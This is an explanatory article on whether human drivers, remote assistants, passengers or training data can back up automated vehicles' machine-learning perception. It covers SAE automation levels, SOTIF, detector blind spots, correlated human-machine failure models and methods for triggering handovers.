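# Human perception as a safety backup for automated vehicles

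## How automated vehicles see the road, and what they can miss

Automated vehicles use sensors and software to do some or all of the driving. Much of that software learns from examples instead of following rules written by engineers, and it can fail on scenes unlike those examples. One proposed remedy is for a human driver, remote helper, passenger or teacher to back up the machine's perception with their own. How much this helps depends on the kind of mistake the machine makes and whether anyone can notice it in time.

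In Taiwan, for example, a white delivery truck overturned and lay across National Highway 1 at 6:35 on the morning of 1 June 2020. Its driver got out and stood near the median to wait for a salvage vehicle. Nine minutes later, according to Taiwan News' *Video shows Tesla on autopilot slam into truck on Taiwan highway* (2020), a Tesla narrowly missed him and hit the truck. Traffic-camera footage described in Fox News' *Tesla smashes into overturned truck while on Autopilot, report says* (2020) shows another vehicle slowing down and driving round the truck.

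The Tesla's driver, who was unhurt, told emergency responders that Autopilot, Tesla's system for steering within a lane and braking for obstacles, was on. The Drive's *Autopilot Blamed for Tesla’s Crash Into Overturned Truck* relies on the same statement, so his word is the only evidence that the software was driving, and none of these reports establishes what the software registered. The case is still useful because almost any attentive driver would recognise a truck lying across a motorway as something to avoid, while a machine can miss it in several different ways.

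### From sensor to steering wheel

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the industry's standard vocabulary, divides driving into subtasks that include detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and controlling steering and speed. Developers commonly build systems that perform these subtasks in sequence, from sensing through perception, prediction and planning to a last stage that turns the plan into steering and braking.

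Automated vehicles first sense their surroundings. Cameras record images, radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, and lidar takes similar measurements with laser pulses, producing a three-dimensional cloud of points. The mix of sensors varies by maker. Ashby (2026) reported in *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US* that the company's newest driver assistance uses ten cameras, five radars and twelve ultrasonic sensors.

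Perception turns the raw data into a list of objects. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) describes a lidar system in which a machine-learning detector takes one frame (a point cloud) and outputs a three-dimensional box for each object it recognises. A tracker then links the boxes from frame to frame, which gives each object a history. Prediction estimates where each object will be in the next few seconds, and the planner chooses a path and speed that keep the vehicle clear of them all.

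The cameras record the white truck as a pale patch that grows as the car approaches, and the radar picks up an echo from something that does not move. The detector should draw a box around the truck, and the tracker should confirm that it is standing still. The prediction is then simply that the truck will stay where it is, and the planner brakes or changes lane. But if the detector draws no box, the later stages receive no information about the truck, and even a planner with sound logic will steer the car down the truck's lane because its data shows the lane as empty.

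The tracker's memory offers some protection against missed detections. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyses a case similar to the one in Taiwan, with a stopped car ahead. In that system, the tracker loses an object once the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames, and five further misses lead to a crash. If the detector handled ten frames a second, those fourteen frames would last 1.4 seconds. Occasional misses therefore do little harm. A detector that cannot recognise a particular shape is more dangerous, because it will probably miss that shape in many consecutive frames.

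### Who watches the road, and who is the fallback

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels. The levels differ in whether the person or the machine watches the road, and in which one acts as the fallback, handling the vehicle when the system fails or reaches its limits.

| Level | What the system does | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warnings and momentary interventions | Driver | Driver |
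| 1 | Steering or speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Steering and speed | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | All the driving, in set conditions | System | A person, when the system asks |
| 4 | All the driving, in set conditions | System | System |
| 5 | All the driving, wherever a person could drive | System | System |

The standard uses the term automated driving system (ADS) for Level 3 and above. The levels describe the role that the design assigns to each party, regardless of what they actually do. A Level 2 driver who is looking at a phone is still the driver and is still responsible for seeing the truck.

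Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), on the road in 2026, is a Level 2 system that steers, accelerates and brakes. FleetPoint's *BMW and Mercedes are pausing eyes-off Level 3 autonomy* notes that it requires the driver's continuous attention, and puts Autopilot in the same class. Even a very capable system can be Level 2. Mercedes-Benz's forthcoming city system will turn at junctions and handle traffic lights, but DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* reports that the company rates it Level 2, and the driver must supervise it throughout.

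At Level 3 the person may stop watching but must remain receptive to a request to take over. SAE International compares this to a fire alarm, which people notice when it goes off even if they haven't been monitoring it. After the request, the system keeps driving for at least several seconds. China approved its first two Level 3 models for public roads in December 2025. Caixin's *Changan Auto Deploys Level 3 Self-Driving Fleet on Public Roads* (2025) reported that Deepal, the electric-car unit of state-owned Changan, then put 46 Level 3 cars into pilot operation in Chongqing. In Germany, by contrast, BMW and Mercedes-Benz are withdrawing their Level 3 options from revised models. S&P Global (2026) points to limited usefulness and regular deactivation that disappointed customers.

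Waymo's robotaxis are the best-known Level 4 service. Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that by November 2026 the company was scaling toward 20,000 vehicles. Nobody on board has to do anything. When a Level 4 vehicle cannot or should not continue, it must reach a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state, without human help. It might park on the shoulder with its hazard lights on or stop in the lane.

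Every level from 1 to 4 also has an *operational design domain*, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the designers intend the feature to work. Changan's approved car has a narrow domain. It drives itself in a single lane, in congested traffic, at up to 50 km/h, according to China Daily's *China grants first Level-3 autonomous driving vehicle permits* (2025). Such a domain excludes many difficulties, but it mostly describes the setting and covers little of what may turn up in it. For example, a dry motorway in the morning, with clear lane markings, can meet every condition and still have a truck lying across it.

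### Working as built, and still unsafe

A car can hit that truck even when every component is working properly. Engineers therefore distinguish two kinds of safety. Functional safety, covered by the standard ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions such as a dead sensor or a failed circuit. *Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), covered by ISO 21448, is the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as built but is not good enough for the situation.

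As Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, set out, the standard sorts driving scenarios within the operational design domain into four areas:

- **Area 1, known and not hazardous.** An upright truck brakes ahead in clear weather, and tests have shown that the vehicle copes.
- **Area 2, known and hazardous.** Low sun blinds a camera, say, and the engineers know it but have not yet dealt with it.
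- **Area 3, unknown and hazardous.** A truck lies on its side, and nobody on the project has thought of it or recorded one.
- **Area 4, unknown and not hazardous.** Something odd happens that nobody foresaw, and the vehicle handles it anyway.

Developers try to shrink Areas 2 and 3. They can fix a scenario in Area 2 with a better sensor, a second sensor of another type or a change to the function, but scenarios in Area 3 have to be found first. Ploeg, de Gelder and colleagues (2021) describe one way to find them in *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles*. Their framework, written for road approval in Singapore, starts from recordings of real driving. Software breaks the recordings into elementary events, describes each with parameters and estimates how those parameters are distributed. Engineers then draw test scenarios from the distributions, favouring the dangerous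 extremes. They run these scenarios in simulation, then run a subset on a test track and on real roads. Vehicles that pass may enter service, where they keep uploading driving data that goes back to the start of the process.

This method finds many dangers that nobody would have listed by hand, but it is weaker on kinds of scene that the recordings do not contain. Sampling the extremes of recorded traffic yields harder braking and shorter gaps, but a truck on its side is not an extreme value of anything measured on upright trucks. Recordings can also easily miss rare kinds of scene. If a kind of scene occurs on average once in ten million kilometres, the chance that ten million kilometres of recording contain no instance of it is e⁻¹, or about 37 per cent. Of a thousand kinds of scene this rare, about 370 would be absent from the data.

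Nobody knows how many kinds of road scenario there are. Fraunhofer's *Complex systems are a challenge for safety* (2021) argues that the road environment keeps changing and that developers cannot fully specify all its scenarios, let alone test them. So developers can shrink Area 3, the set of unknown hazardous scenarios, but no test can show that it is empty.

### Why learned perception fails on rare scenes

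A machine-learning *blind spot* is a kind of scene that a vehicle's system handles wrongly because its training did not prepare it. A detector learns from images or point clouds in which people have drawn boxes around the objects. Training adjusts the detector's internal numbers until its boxes match the human ones. Most trucks in this data are upright, so the detector becomes good at recognising rear doors, tail lights and tyres touching the road. A truck on its side may show its roof or underbody instead. Patel and colleagues list this failure to generalise to new events among the inherent limits of machine learning, along with inconsistent behaviour on nearly identical inputs.

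Gaps in training can involve ordinary things, such as the flashing lights of emergency vehicles. *PaniCar* (2025) tested four widely used object detectors on footage of these vehicles and found that the lights impaired them. The researchers augmented the training data to counter this, and they expect that adding real night-time images of flashing lights would help further. They did not test Tesla's detectors, so the result does not explain any particular Tesla crash. It does suggest that incomplete training data is part of the problem, and that developers can repair a gap once they know about it.

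Sensors also have limits that training cannot remove. Ploeg and colleagues mention "ghosts" in radar measurements and cameras blinded by direct sunlight. *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer, 2023) reports how often lidar missed objects in different areas around a car. The researchers drove a car with four roof-mounted lidars, mostly on highways near Stuttgart, divided the surroundings into cells of 20 by 10 metres and calculated a miss rate for each cell. Detection was better close to the car, but a car needs to detect a stationary truck from far away. The study disregarded anything more than 140 metres ahead as outside the lidar's optimal range, and a car at 100 km/h covers that distance in about five seconds.

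A common type of classifier calculates its confidence by computing a raw score for each class on a fixed list, raising *e* to the power of each score, and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The outputs therefore always add up to one, whatever is in the picture. If the raw scores for "truck", "car" and "background" are 1, 0 and 6, the probability for "background" is 99 per cent. This figure measures how high one class scores relative to the others on the list, not how closely the scene resembles anything in the training data, so an unfamiliar object can get a very high probability for the wrong class.

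*Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) argues that past accidents could have been avoided if the systems had assigned high uncertainty to their wrong predictions and then raised an alarm or handed control back to the driver. That's a reasonable hope, but a mistake made with no sign of uncertainty (an *undetected error*) wouldn't trigger either response.

### Missed objects and phantom ones

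A detector can miss a real object, which is called a false negative, or report an object that isn't there, which is called a false positive or phantom object. Adee and colleagues link false negatives to a car failing to brake when it should, and false positives to a car braking when it need not. They suggest looking at steel bridges and tin cans as sources of phantoms for highway radar.

Reducing false detections tends to increase missed objects, and vice versa. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* studies a detector made of several separately trained networks. The detector uses their outputs to compute an uncertainty value for each detection, and discards detections above a threshold before they reach the planner. A stricter threshold removes more false detections but also discards some real objects. The threshold also cannot help with a truck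 that none of the networks detected, because there is no detection to evaluate.

A fatal crash in Florida in 2016 illustrates this trade-off. A Tesla on Autopilot drove under a trailer that was turning across the highway. *Savvy* (2024) relays Tesla's explanation that the camera failed to pick out the trailer's white side against a bright sky, and that the radar's filter for preventing false braking screened out the trailer as an overhead road sign.

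A human backup has more time to deal with needless braking than with a missed object. Needless braking endangers the traffic behind, but it leaves the vehicle slow or stopped, so somebody can then take a look. SAE International gives the example of a driverless car that stops for an object that appears too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to go on. The bag is real, so it is not strictly a phantom, but the stop was still unnecessary. After a miss, the car keeps going, and a human has only the seconds before impact to help.

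### Five places for a human

The argument for adding a human is that people may recognise what the machine does not. What they can do about it depends on where they sit. At Level 2 the human is a *watching driver*, who has to notice a hazard such as a truck without being prompted, then brake. Tesla owners interviewed for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) described doing this for potholes, debris and other things the system had failed to detect.

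At Level 3, the human must take over driving when the system requests it, and may have been reading until then. If the system has not registered a truck, it may not issue a request.

A driverless vehicle can get help from a *remote assistant* in an operations centre, perhaps in another city. The assistant gives information or advice, usually after the vehicle has stopped or sent a request, but the vehicle still drives itself.

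Under the SAE definitions, the *passenger* has no role in operating the vehicle, but passengers can still notice hazards. One of the Tesla owners did not see an object in the road until their fiancé pointed it out, and the car's display did not show it either. Some researchers want to detect when a passenger notices a hazard by reading signs of alarm from the passenger's brain and body, without waiting for anyone to speak.

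Finally, a human can be a *source of training data*. Developers record how people correct the machine, or what they mark in its recordings, and train the next version on it. This would not have helped the man on the Taiwanese median, but it could move overturned trucks out of Area 3 for cars built or updated later.

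## Why a person might catch what the machine misses

The argument for a human backup starts from the limits of training data. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduce it in *Passenger hazard perception based on EEG signals for highly automated driving vehicles* with two crashes, the one in Taiwan and a 2018 collision with a cyclist who was crossing a road at night. (An electroencephalogram, or EEG, records the brain's electrical activity.) The Tsinghua University researchers blame both crashes on training samples that cover too few scenes. They describe humans as advanced "sensors" and "decision-makers" whose perception could fill the gaps.

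The group still makes this argument in *EEG-Driven Decoding Framework for Passenger Hazard Perception in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), where the passenger doesn't drive and the vehicle uses the passenger's reactions as an extra signal about risk. Both papers emphasise anticipation. A passenger who sees a pedestrian near the kerb, or a car drawing level in the next lane, becomes more alert before anything dangerous has happened.

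There is good reason to expect people and detectors to fail on different scenes. A detector trained mostly on upright trucks may not recognise an overturned one. Someone who has never seen a truck on its side still knows that trucks are solid, that tall things can topple, and that a man standing on a motorway is probably there because of the large white object behind him. If the detector misses objects because its training data lacked similar examples, a person should easily recognise many of them.

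The Taiwanese crash is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Tan and colleagues write that the car mistook the truck for a white cloud, but none of the crash reports establishes that. And if Autopilot was on, the car already had a human backup, its driver. The Tsinghua experiments don't settle the matter either, because they used common hazards, such as pedestrians crossing and cars cutting in, and the argument depends on how well people handle rare ones.

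### Multiplying two miss rates

A hazard gets past both the machine and the person with this probability:

P(both miss) = P(machine misses) × P(person misses, given that the machine missed)

Suppose the machine misses 1 hazard in 10,000, and a person driving alone misses 1 in 100. (All numbers in this example are invented.) If the misses are independent, the person also misses 1 in 100 of the hazards the machine misses, so both miss only 1 hazard in a million. Adding the person would cut misses by a factor of 100, even though the person alone misses far more hazards than the machine does.

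Engineers have used the same multiplication to make testing practical. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) sets a target of a one-in-a-billion chance per hour of a dangerous sensing mistake. Checking one system to that standard would take around a billion examples, but around 100,000 for each system would be enough if a car had separate sensing systems whose mistakes were close to independent.

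The formula needs the person's miss rate on the 1 in 10,000 hazards that the machine missed, but 1 in 100 is their average over all hazards. Those missed hazards are so rare that missing every one of them would raise the person's overall miss rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. A driver's ordinary record is therefore almost no use for predicting how well they would do as a backup.

### Hard for one, hard for the other

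Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s, when they had separate teams write the same program in the hope that the teams would make different mistakes and the resulting systems would be very reliable. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why the gain in reliability would be smaller than they hoped.

Their model gives each input *x* a difficulty, θ(*x*), which is the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. Two teams that never communicate will both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs (E stands for the average), that gives:

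P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the product of the two average failure rates. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero if every input is equally hard and positive otherwise. When one program fails, the input is more likely to be a hard one, so the other program is more likely to have failed too.

The variance can account for most of the joint failure rate. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a toy example with five possible inputs, in which a program fails 0.58 per cent of the time on average. Multiplying that rate by itself suggests that two programs will fail together 0.0034 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 0.37 per cent, about 110 times higher.

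The best-known experiment, by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, found the same pattern. They had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran each on a million test cases. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, so multiplying their individual failure rates could not have predicted the gain from combining them. Even so, groups of three programs that decided by majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) puts the average gain in such experiments at one or two orders of magnitude.

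A person and a neural network differ much more than two programming teams do, so they need a model in which each has its own difficulties. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, supplied one for programs written by different methods. Applied to hazards on the road, it reads:

P(both miss) = P(machine misses) × P(person misses) + Cov(*m*, *h*)

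Here *m*(*x*) and *h*(*x*) are the probabilities that the machine and the human miss hazard *x*. The covariance is positive if hazards that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other.

Suppose that 1 hazard in 1,000 is of a kind the machine handles badly. The machine misses 1 in 20 of those and 1 in 20,000 of the rest, so its overall miss rate is still about 1 in 10,000. In every row of the table, the person misses about 1 in 100 hazards overall.

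| The machine's difficult hazards | Person misses, of these | Person misses, of the rest | Both miss, per million hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overturned trucks in daylight, easy for people | 0.1% | 1% | 0.55 |
| Hazards of average difficulty for people | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| Dark objects in fog, hard for people too | 50% | 0.95% | 25 |

The proponents are counting on the first row. Littlewood and Miller proved that such better-than-independent pairs are possible in theory, but evidence for them is thin. When Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation from two sets of experimental data, it was positive for the Knight and Leveson programs and negative in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which Littlewood and colleagues call rather contrived. They conclude that engineers have to measure the dependence between two systems and can't assume there is none.

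On the road, human and machine failures could plausibly be correlated either positively or negatively. Eyes and cameras both need light, so darkness, fog and glare should make both of them worse, and neither can see round a parked van. An odd-looking object in plain view should favour the person. It seems unclear how these cases balance out in real traffic. Strigini (2021), discussing a vehicle's various safety systems in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, says nobody knows which situations defeat each one, how much those situations overlap or how often they come up.

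### A person who is looking half the time

All of this assumes that the person is looking. Suppose instead that they attend to the road half the time. When they do attend, they recognise 70 per cent of the hazards that the machine missed, early enough to act. They catch 0.5 × 0.7, or 35 per cent, and miss the other 65 per cent:

P(both miss) = 1/10,000 × 0.65 = 65 in a million

The machine alone misses 100 in a million, and the backup cuts that by 35 per cent, to 65. This is still 65 times the one in a million expected under independence. Perfecting recognition alone would lower the rate to 50 in a million, while perfecting attention alone would lower it to 30, so on these numbers it would be better to work on attention.

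How much the person attends may itself depend on the machine. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, dealt with this in a study of breast X-rays, where software highlights suspicious features and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient. They first wrote down a formula with a covariance term, like the one above. Then they set it aside for a more general one, because they couldn't be sure that readers behave the same way with the software as without it:

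P(person fails) = P(person fails | machine succeeds) × P(machine succeeds) + P(person fails | machine fails) × P(machine fails)

The vertical bar means "given that". In their illustration, a reader of a difficult X-ray wrongly clears a patient with cancer 40 per cent of the time if the software has highlighted the right features, and 90 per cent of the time if it hasn't. On easy X-rays the figures are 14 and 18 per cent. Improving the software on difficult cases helps more, even though nine-tenths of cases are easy. Making it ten times more reliable on difficult cases lowers the overall failure rate from 18.9 to 17.1 per cent. The same improvement on easy cases lowers the rate only to 18.7 per cent, because readers do nearly as well there without the software's help. The numbers are hypothetical, though the researchers consider their size realistic.

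An X-ray reader has to make a decision every time, but a car's software stays in control unless somebody intervenes, so an inattentive person leaves its mistakes uncorrected. People in cars may also change as they get used to the software. Strigini and colleagues expected X-ray readers to become more complacent with time, or perhaps better at spotting the software's failures.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply this reasoning to test vehicles with a *safety driver*, a trained employee who supervises the car and intervenes when it errs. They think better driving software will most likely make the safety driver worse at intervening, because the driver will be less aware of the surroundings and slower to believe that intervention is needed.

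They also point out that a backup's success depends on which failures the machine produces. Suppose half of the 100 misses per million above are of a kind the person catches 60 per cent of the time, and half are of a kind the person catches 10 per cent of the time. The person catches 35 in all. An update then removes all the misses of the first kind. The machine now misses half as many, but the person catches only 5 of the remaining 50, even though their attention and skill have not changed. The number that get past both falls from 65 to 45.

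Test fleets record *disengagements*, the occasions when control passes from the software to the safety driver, but these records are a poor measure of how much the driver contributes to safety. Zhao and colleagues explain that the records include unnecessary interventions and omit dangerous situations that both the car and the driver missed and that ended well by luck. Without a count of those situations, we can't work out what share of the machine's misses a driver catches.

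### When the machine was right

A person who can correct the machine can also overrule it when it is right. Let *m* be the probability that the machine errs in a given situation, *c* the share of its errors that the person corrects, and *w* the share of its correct decisions that the person turns into errors. If both kinds of error do equal harm, the person is a net benefit only when:

*m* × *c* > (1 − *m*) × *w*

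With *m* at 1 in 10,000 and *c* at 35 per cent, *w* must stay below about 1 in 28,600. Most needless interventions are harmless. If 1 in 100 of them caused an error as bad as the ones the person prevents, the person could intervene needlessly in about 1 in 286 situations before cancelling out the benefit. If the machine became ten times more reliable and nothing else changed, that limit would fall to about 1 in 2,860. Zhao and colleagues mention ordinary reasons for needless interventions, such as an uncomfortable ride or a driver's doubt that the car can handle an unfamiliar traffic pattern.

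Research on human–AI teams outside driving suggests that this loss is often large. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compared them using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. The combinations beat people alone by 0.64 but did 0.23 worse than whichever was better in that experiment, people alone or AI alone.

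The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54.

Two tasks from one set of experiments show how this happens. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent of the time and the two together 90 per cent. If the errors had been independent, at least one partner would have been right on 88 per cent of the hotel reviews. So people probably often had the correct answer available and chose the other one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

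A newer analysis by the same researchers, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers generative AI and reaches a similar result. They used AI agents to find and code the studies, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, combinations did worse than the better partner by 0.35. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, but the researchers warn that this is a correlation and that the human checks on their automated pipeline were small.

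Neither analysis settles the question for cars. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, whereas someone supervising a car usually has to notice a problem unprompted and within seconds. The experiments also varied enormously, and they measured overall performance, which would barely change if a backup helped once in 10,000 cases. A weaker partner who has a say in every decision tends to make the stronger one perform worse, and that pattern does carry over to cars.

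### When the machine is the better driver on average

Some robotaxis now crash less often than human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two studies by Kusano and colleagues of Waymo cars running with no human driver. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80 per cent fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55 per cent fewer crashes reported to the police than a human benchmark. The second covered 56.7 million miles, split the crashes into eleven types, and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

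Insurance records support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Property damage claims were 88 per cent lower than for the general driving population, and injury claims were 92 per cent lower. Compared with newer human-driven cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were still 86 and 90 per cent.

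Such comparisons are reliable only when the human and automated data cover similar incidents and driving conditions. Robotaxi operators report small bumps that most drivers would never mention, and their cars drive in particular cities on particular kinds of road. The 7.1-million-mile study therefore corrected for vehicle type, road type and underreporting, since uncorrected figures can mislead. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, against about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers, but cautions against comparing them directly. The autonomous figure includes near misses and software anomalies, and it was calculated by dividing incidents from several places by miles driven in California alone.

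Other limits are harder to correct for. Calculating a crash rate requires mileage data, so these studies can only cover operators that publish it. The human average includes drunk and reckless drivers, so an alert, sober supervisor may be much better than the benchmark. Waymo's cars can also get advice from remote staff, so their record already includes some human help.

Deaths are a separate problem because they are so rare. Strigini cites a calculation by the research organisation RAND that automated vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to give 95 per cent confidence that they match human drivers, who cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026, but manufacturers keep updating their software, so the same system did not drive all those miles. Strong evidence gathered before road testing can shorten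 the test. In a model by Strigini and colleagues, engineers who are already 90 per cent confident that their system meets a much stricter safety goal need only about a quarter of the miles.

The injury figures are solid enough, though, to rule out letting an average driver take over at random moments. If a machine has 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than that driver, the driver has five times its rate, so random takeovers would make the car more dangerous. A person should take over only in scenes where the machine's risk is higher than the person's risk plus the risk of the handover. If the person's risk were the same everywhere, the machine's risk in such a scene would have to be more than five times its own average.

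A blind spot can easily meet that threshold. In the invented example of the overturned trucks, the machine is a hundred times better than the person across all hazards, but it misses 5 per cent of the trucks, fifty times the person's 0.1 per cent. The person's help is valuable in scenes like this and a liability in almost all others, so somebody or something has to recognise such a scene within seconds. The machine can't do that if it misses the truck without any sign of doubt.

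## How the system decides that it needs a human

At Level 3, and in most driverless fleets, a human gets involved only after the vehicle's software sends a request. Typically, the software computes a single score from sensor data or the driving system's internal calculations, and sends a request when the score passes a threshold. The score may measure the network's uncertainty, how unfamiliar the scene is, how closely the scene resembles earlier failures, or how much the outputs of two systems differ. Developers also write fixed rules that require a human's confirmation regardless of the score.

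### Measuring doubt

A classifier already produces a probability for each class, so the cheapest trigger reuses those numbers. It calculates their *entropy*, which is high when the probability spreads evenly over the classes and low when one class has nearly all of it:

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

Here *p*ₖ is the probability of class *k*, and Σ is the sum over all classes. With three classes, entropy runs from zero to about 1.58 bits. The weakness is that a confidently wrong answer also has low entropy. The earlier classifier's output, which gave "background" 99 per cent, has an entropy of 0.08 bits, so the car would drive on without sending a request.

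Developers can get a better measure by training several networks for the same task, each from a different random start or on a different sample of the data. They average the networks' probabilities and split the entropy of that average into two parts:

*H*(average of the networks) = average *H* of each network + disagreement

Suppose two networks classify an object as either "truck" or "background". If both assign 50 per cent to each label, perhaps because the image is blurred, the entropy of their average prediction is 1 bit and their disagreement is zero. If one gives "truck" 99 per cent and the other gives it 1 per cent, the average and its entropy are unchanged, but each network's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits. The other 0.92 bits are disagreement, which suggests that the training data did not determine the answer, so disagreement is a better sign of a blind spot than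 total entropy.

*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) makes a similar distinction for networks that predict the outcomes of driving decisions. It measures gaps in learning by the spread between the networks' predictions, and the randomness of traffic by the variance within each network's predictions. The vehicle's controller then adjusts to the total uncertainty. *Autonomous Driving With Perception Uncertainties* (2024) uses several networks to estimate the distance to the car ahead from camera images, for cruise control. A car can therefore use its uncertainty estimates without involving a human, for instance by keeping a longer gap.

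Running several networks takes several times the computing power, and they are often trained on the same recordings. If none of those recordings contains a truck on its side, all the networks may classify a road blocked by one as clear.

### Recognising unfamiliar scenes

Another kind of trigger measures how unusual the input is instead of using the network's answer. To get from an image to an answer, a network computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called features. Developers fit a statistical model to the features of the training scenes, and the system scores each new scene by how improbable its features are under that model. An overturned truck might produce an unusual pattern of features even when the network assigns high confidence to a wrong answer.

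Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested this on two driving networks. They measured how well each score identified failures by the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For a network that maps lanes, the best unfamiliarity score reached 0.729. For VAD, a network that plans a path from camera images, two versions of the score reached 0.500 and 0.526. VAD failed if its planned path strayed more than two metres on average from the one a human driver had taken, or hit another road user that the human's path avoided.

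Unfamiliar scenes and difficult scenes are evidently different. A parade float may look like nothing in the training data and still be easy to avoid, whereas the planner often failed on bends, which are common. Its sideways error after three seconds exceeded one metre in 52.5 per cent of frames on strongly curved paths, compared with 24.7 per cent on nearly straight ones.

Unfamiliarity scores can also help after a driver has taken over from the software. *DRARL* (2025) used one to work out why the driver had done so, by looking for the moment when a nearby object began to move improbably. It correctly classified 2,221 of 2,400 frames from casual takeovers, in which the software had not failed. This could help remove needless interventions from disengagement records.

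### Learning from past failures

Developers can also train a network to predict failure directly. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, divided about 150,000 driving sequences from Switzerland into three equal sets. On the first set, they trained a network to predict a human driver's speed and steering from video and recent driving data. They ran it on the second set and marked a failure wherever its prediction differed from the human's driving by more than a fixed amount, such as 5 km/h or 10 degrees of steering. They then trained another network to predict whether such a failure would occur within two seconds. This second network needed separate data because the driving network made unrealistically few mistakes on scenes it had trained on.

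On the third set, the researchers handed the riskiest quarter of the driving to a human and report a safety gain of 154 per cent over a baseline that handed over the same amount at regular intervals. The trained predictor also performed better than a measure of the driving network's own uncertainty. But with a stricter definition of failure (2 km/h or 5 degrees), the gain over the baseline was only 19 per cent. Handing over a quarter of all driving is also a heavy demand, and a car whose speed differs from a human driver's by 5 km/h isn't necessarily in danger.

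*Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2020) describes a failure predictor trained on real disengagements of BMW research cars. It needs only data on the car's state and the number of objects the car has detected, so it can work with any driving system. It predicted failures up to seven seconds ahead with over 80 per cent accuracy. A version with camera images, described in *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (2022), exceeded 85 per cent, with false alarms on 20 per cent of the safe sequences. The test data covered just 14 hours of driving. The method's main limit is that it can only recognise kinds of situation it has seen before, as the Technical University of Munich, where it was developed, acknowledges in *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance*.

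Recent predictors read the driving network's features as well. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained one to warn of collisions, traffic-light and stop-sign violations, and wrong turns in a simulator. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 5 per cent of safe frames, it warned of 49.7 per cent of one driving network's failures. The average warning time was 0.70 seconds with missed failures counted as zero, or about 1.4 seconds for the failures it caught. At the simulator's 20 frames a second, a 5 per cent false-alarm rate means about one frame with a false alarm every second, though these probably come in clusters. The researchers also chose this threshold using the test routes, so the predictor might do worse on new roads.

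Advani and colleagues found that a trained predictor scored 0.844 on the planner for which unfamiliarity was useless. A predictor that used only the car's motion, its planned path and the navigation command scored 0.900, and adding the network's features did not improve its score. Several predictors scored above 0.9 at spotting paths that would end up pointing the wrong way, but mostly because such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. On sharp curves alone, all of them were close to chance.

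### Comparing two systems

If two separately built systems give different answers, at least one is probably wrong. Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Arguing Machines*, compared Tesla's first-generation Autopilot with a neural network of their own that calculated a steering angle from video. The comparison has three steps:

1. Cap both steering angles at 10 degrees either way and rescale them to run from −1 to 1.
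2. Take the difference between them in each video frame and add up the differences over 30 frames, or one second.
3. Alert the driver if the total exceeds a threshold.

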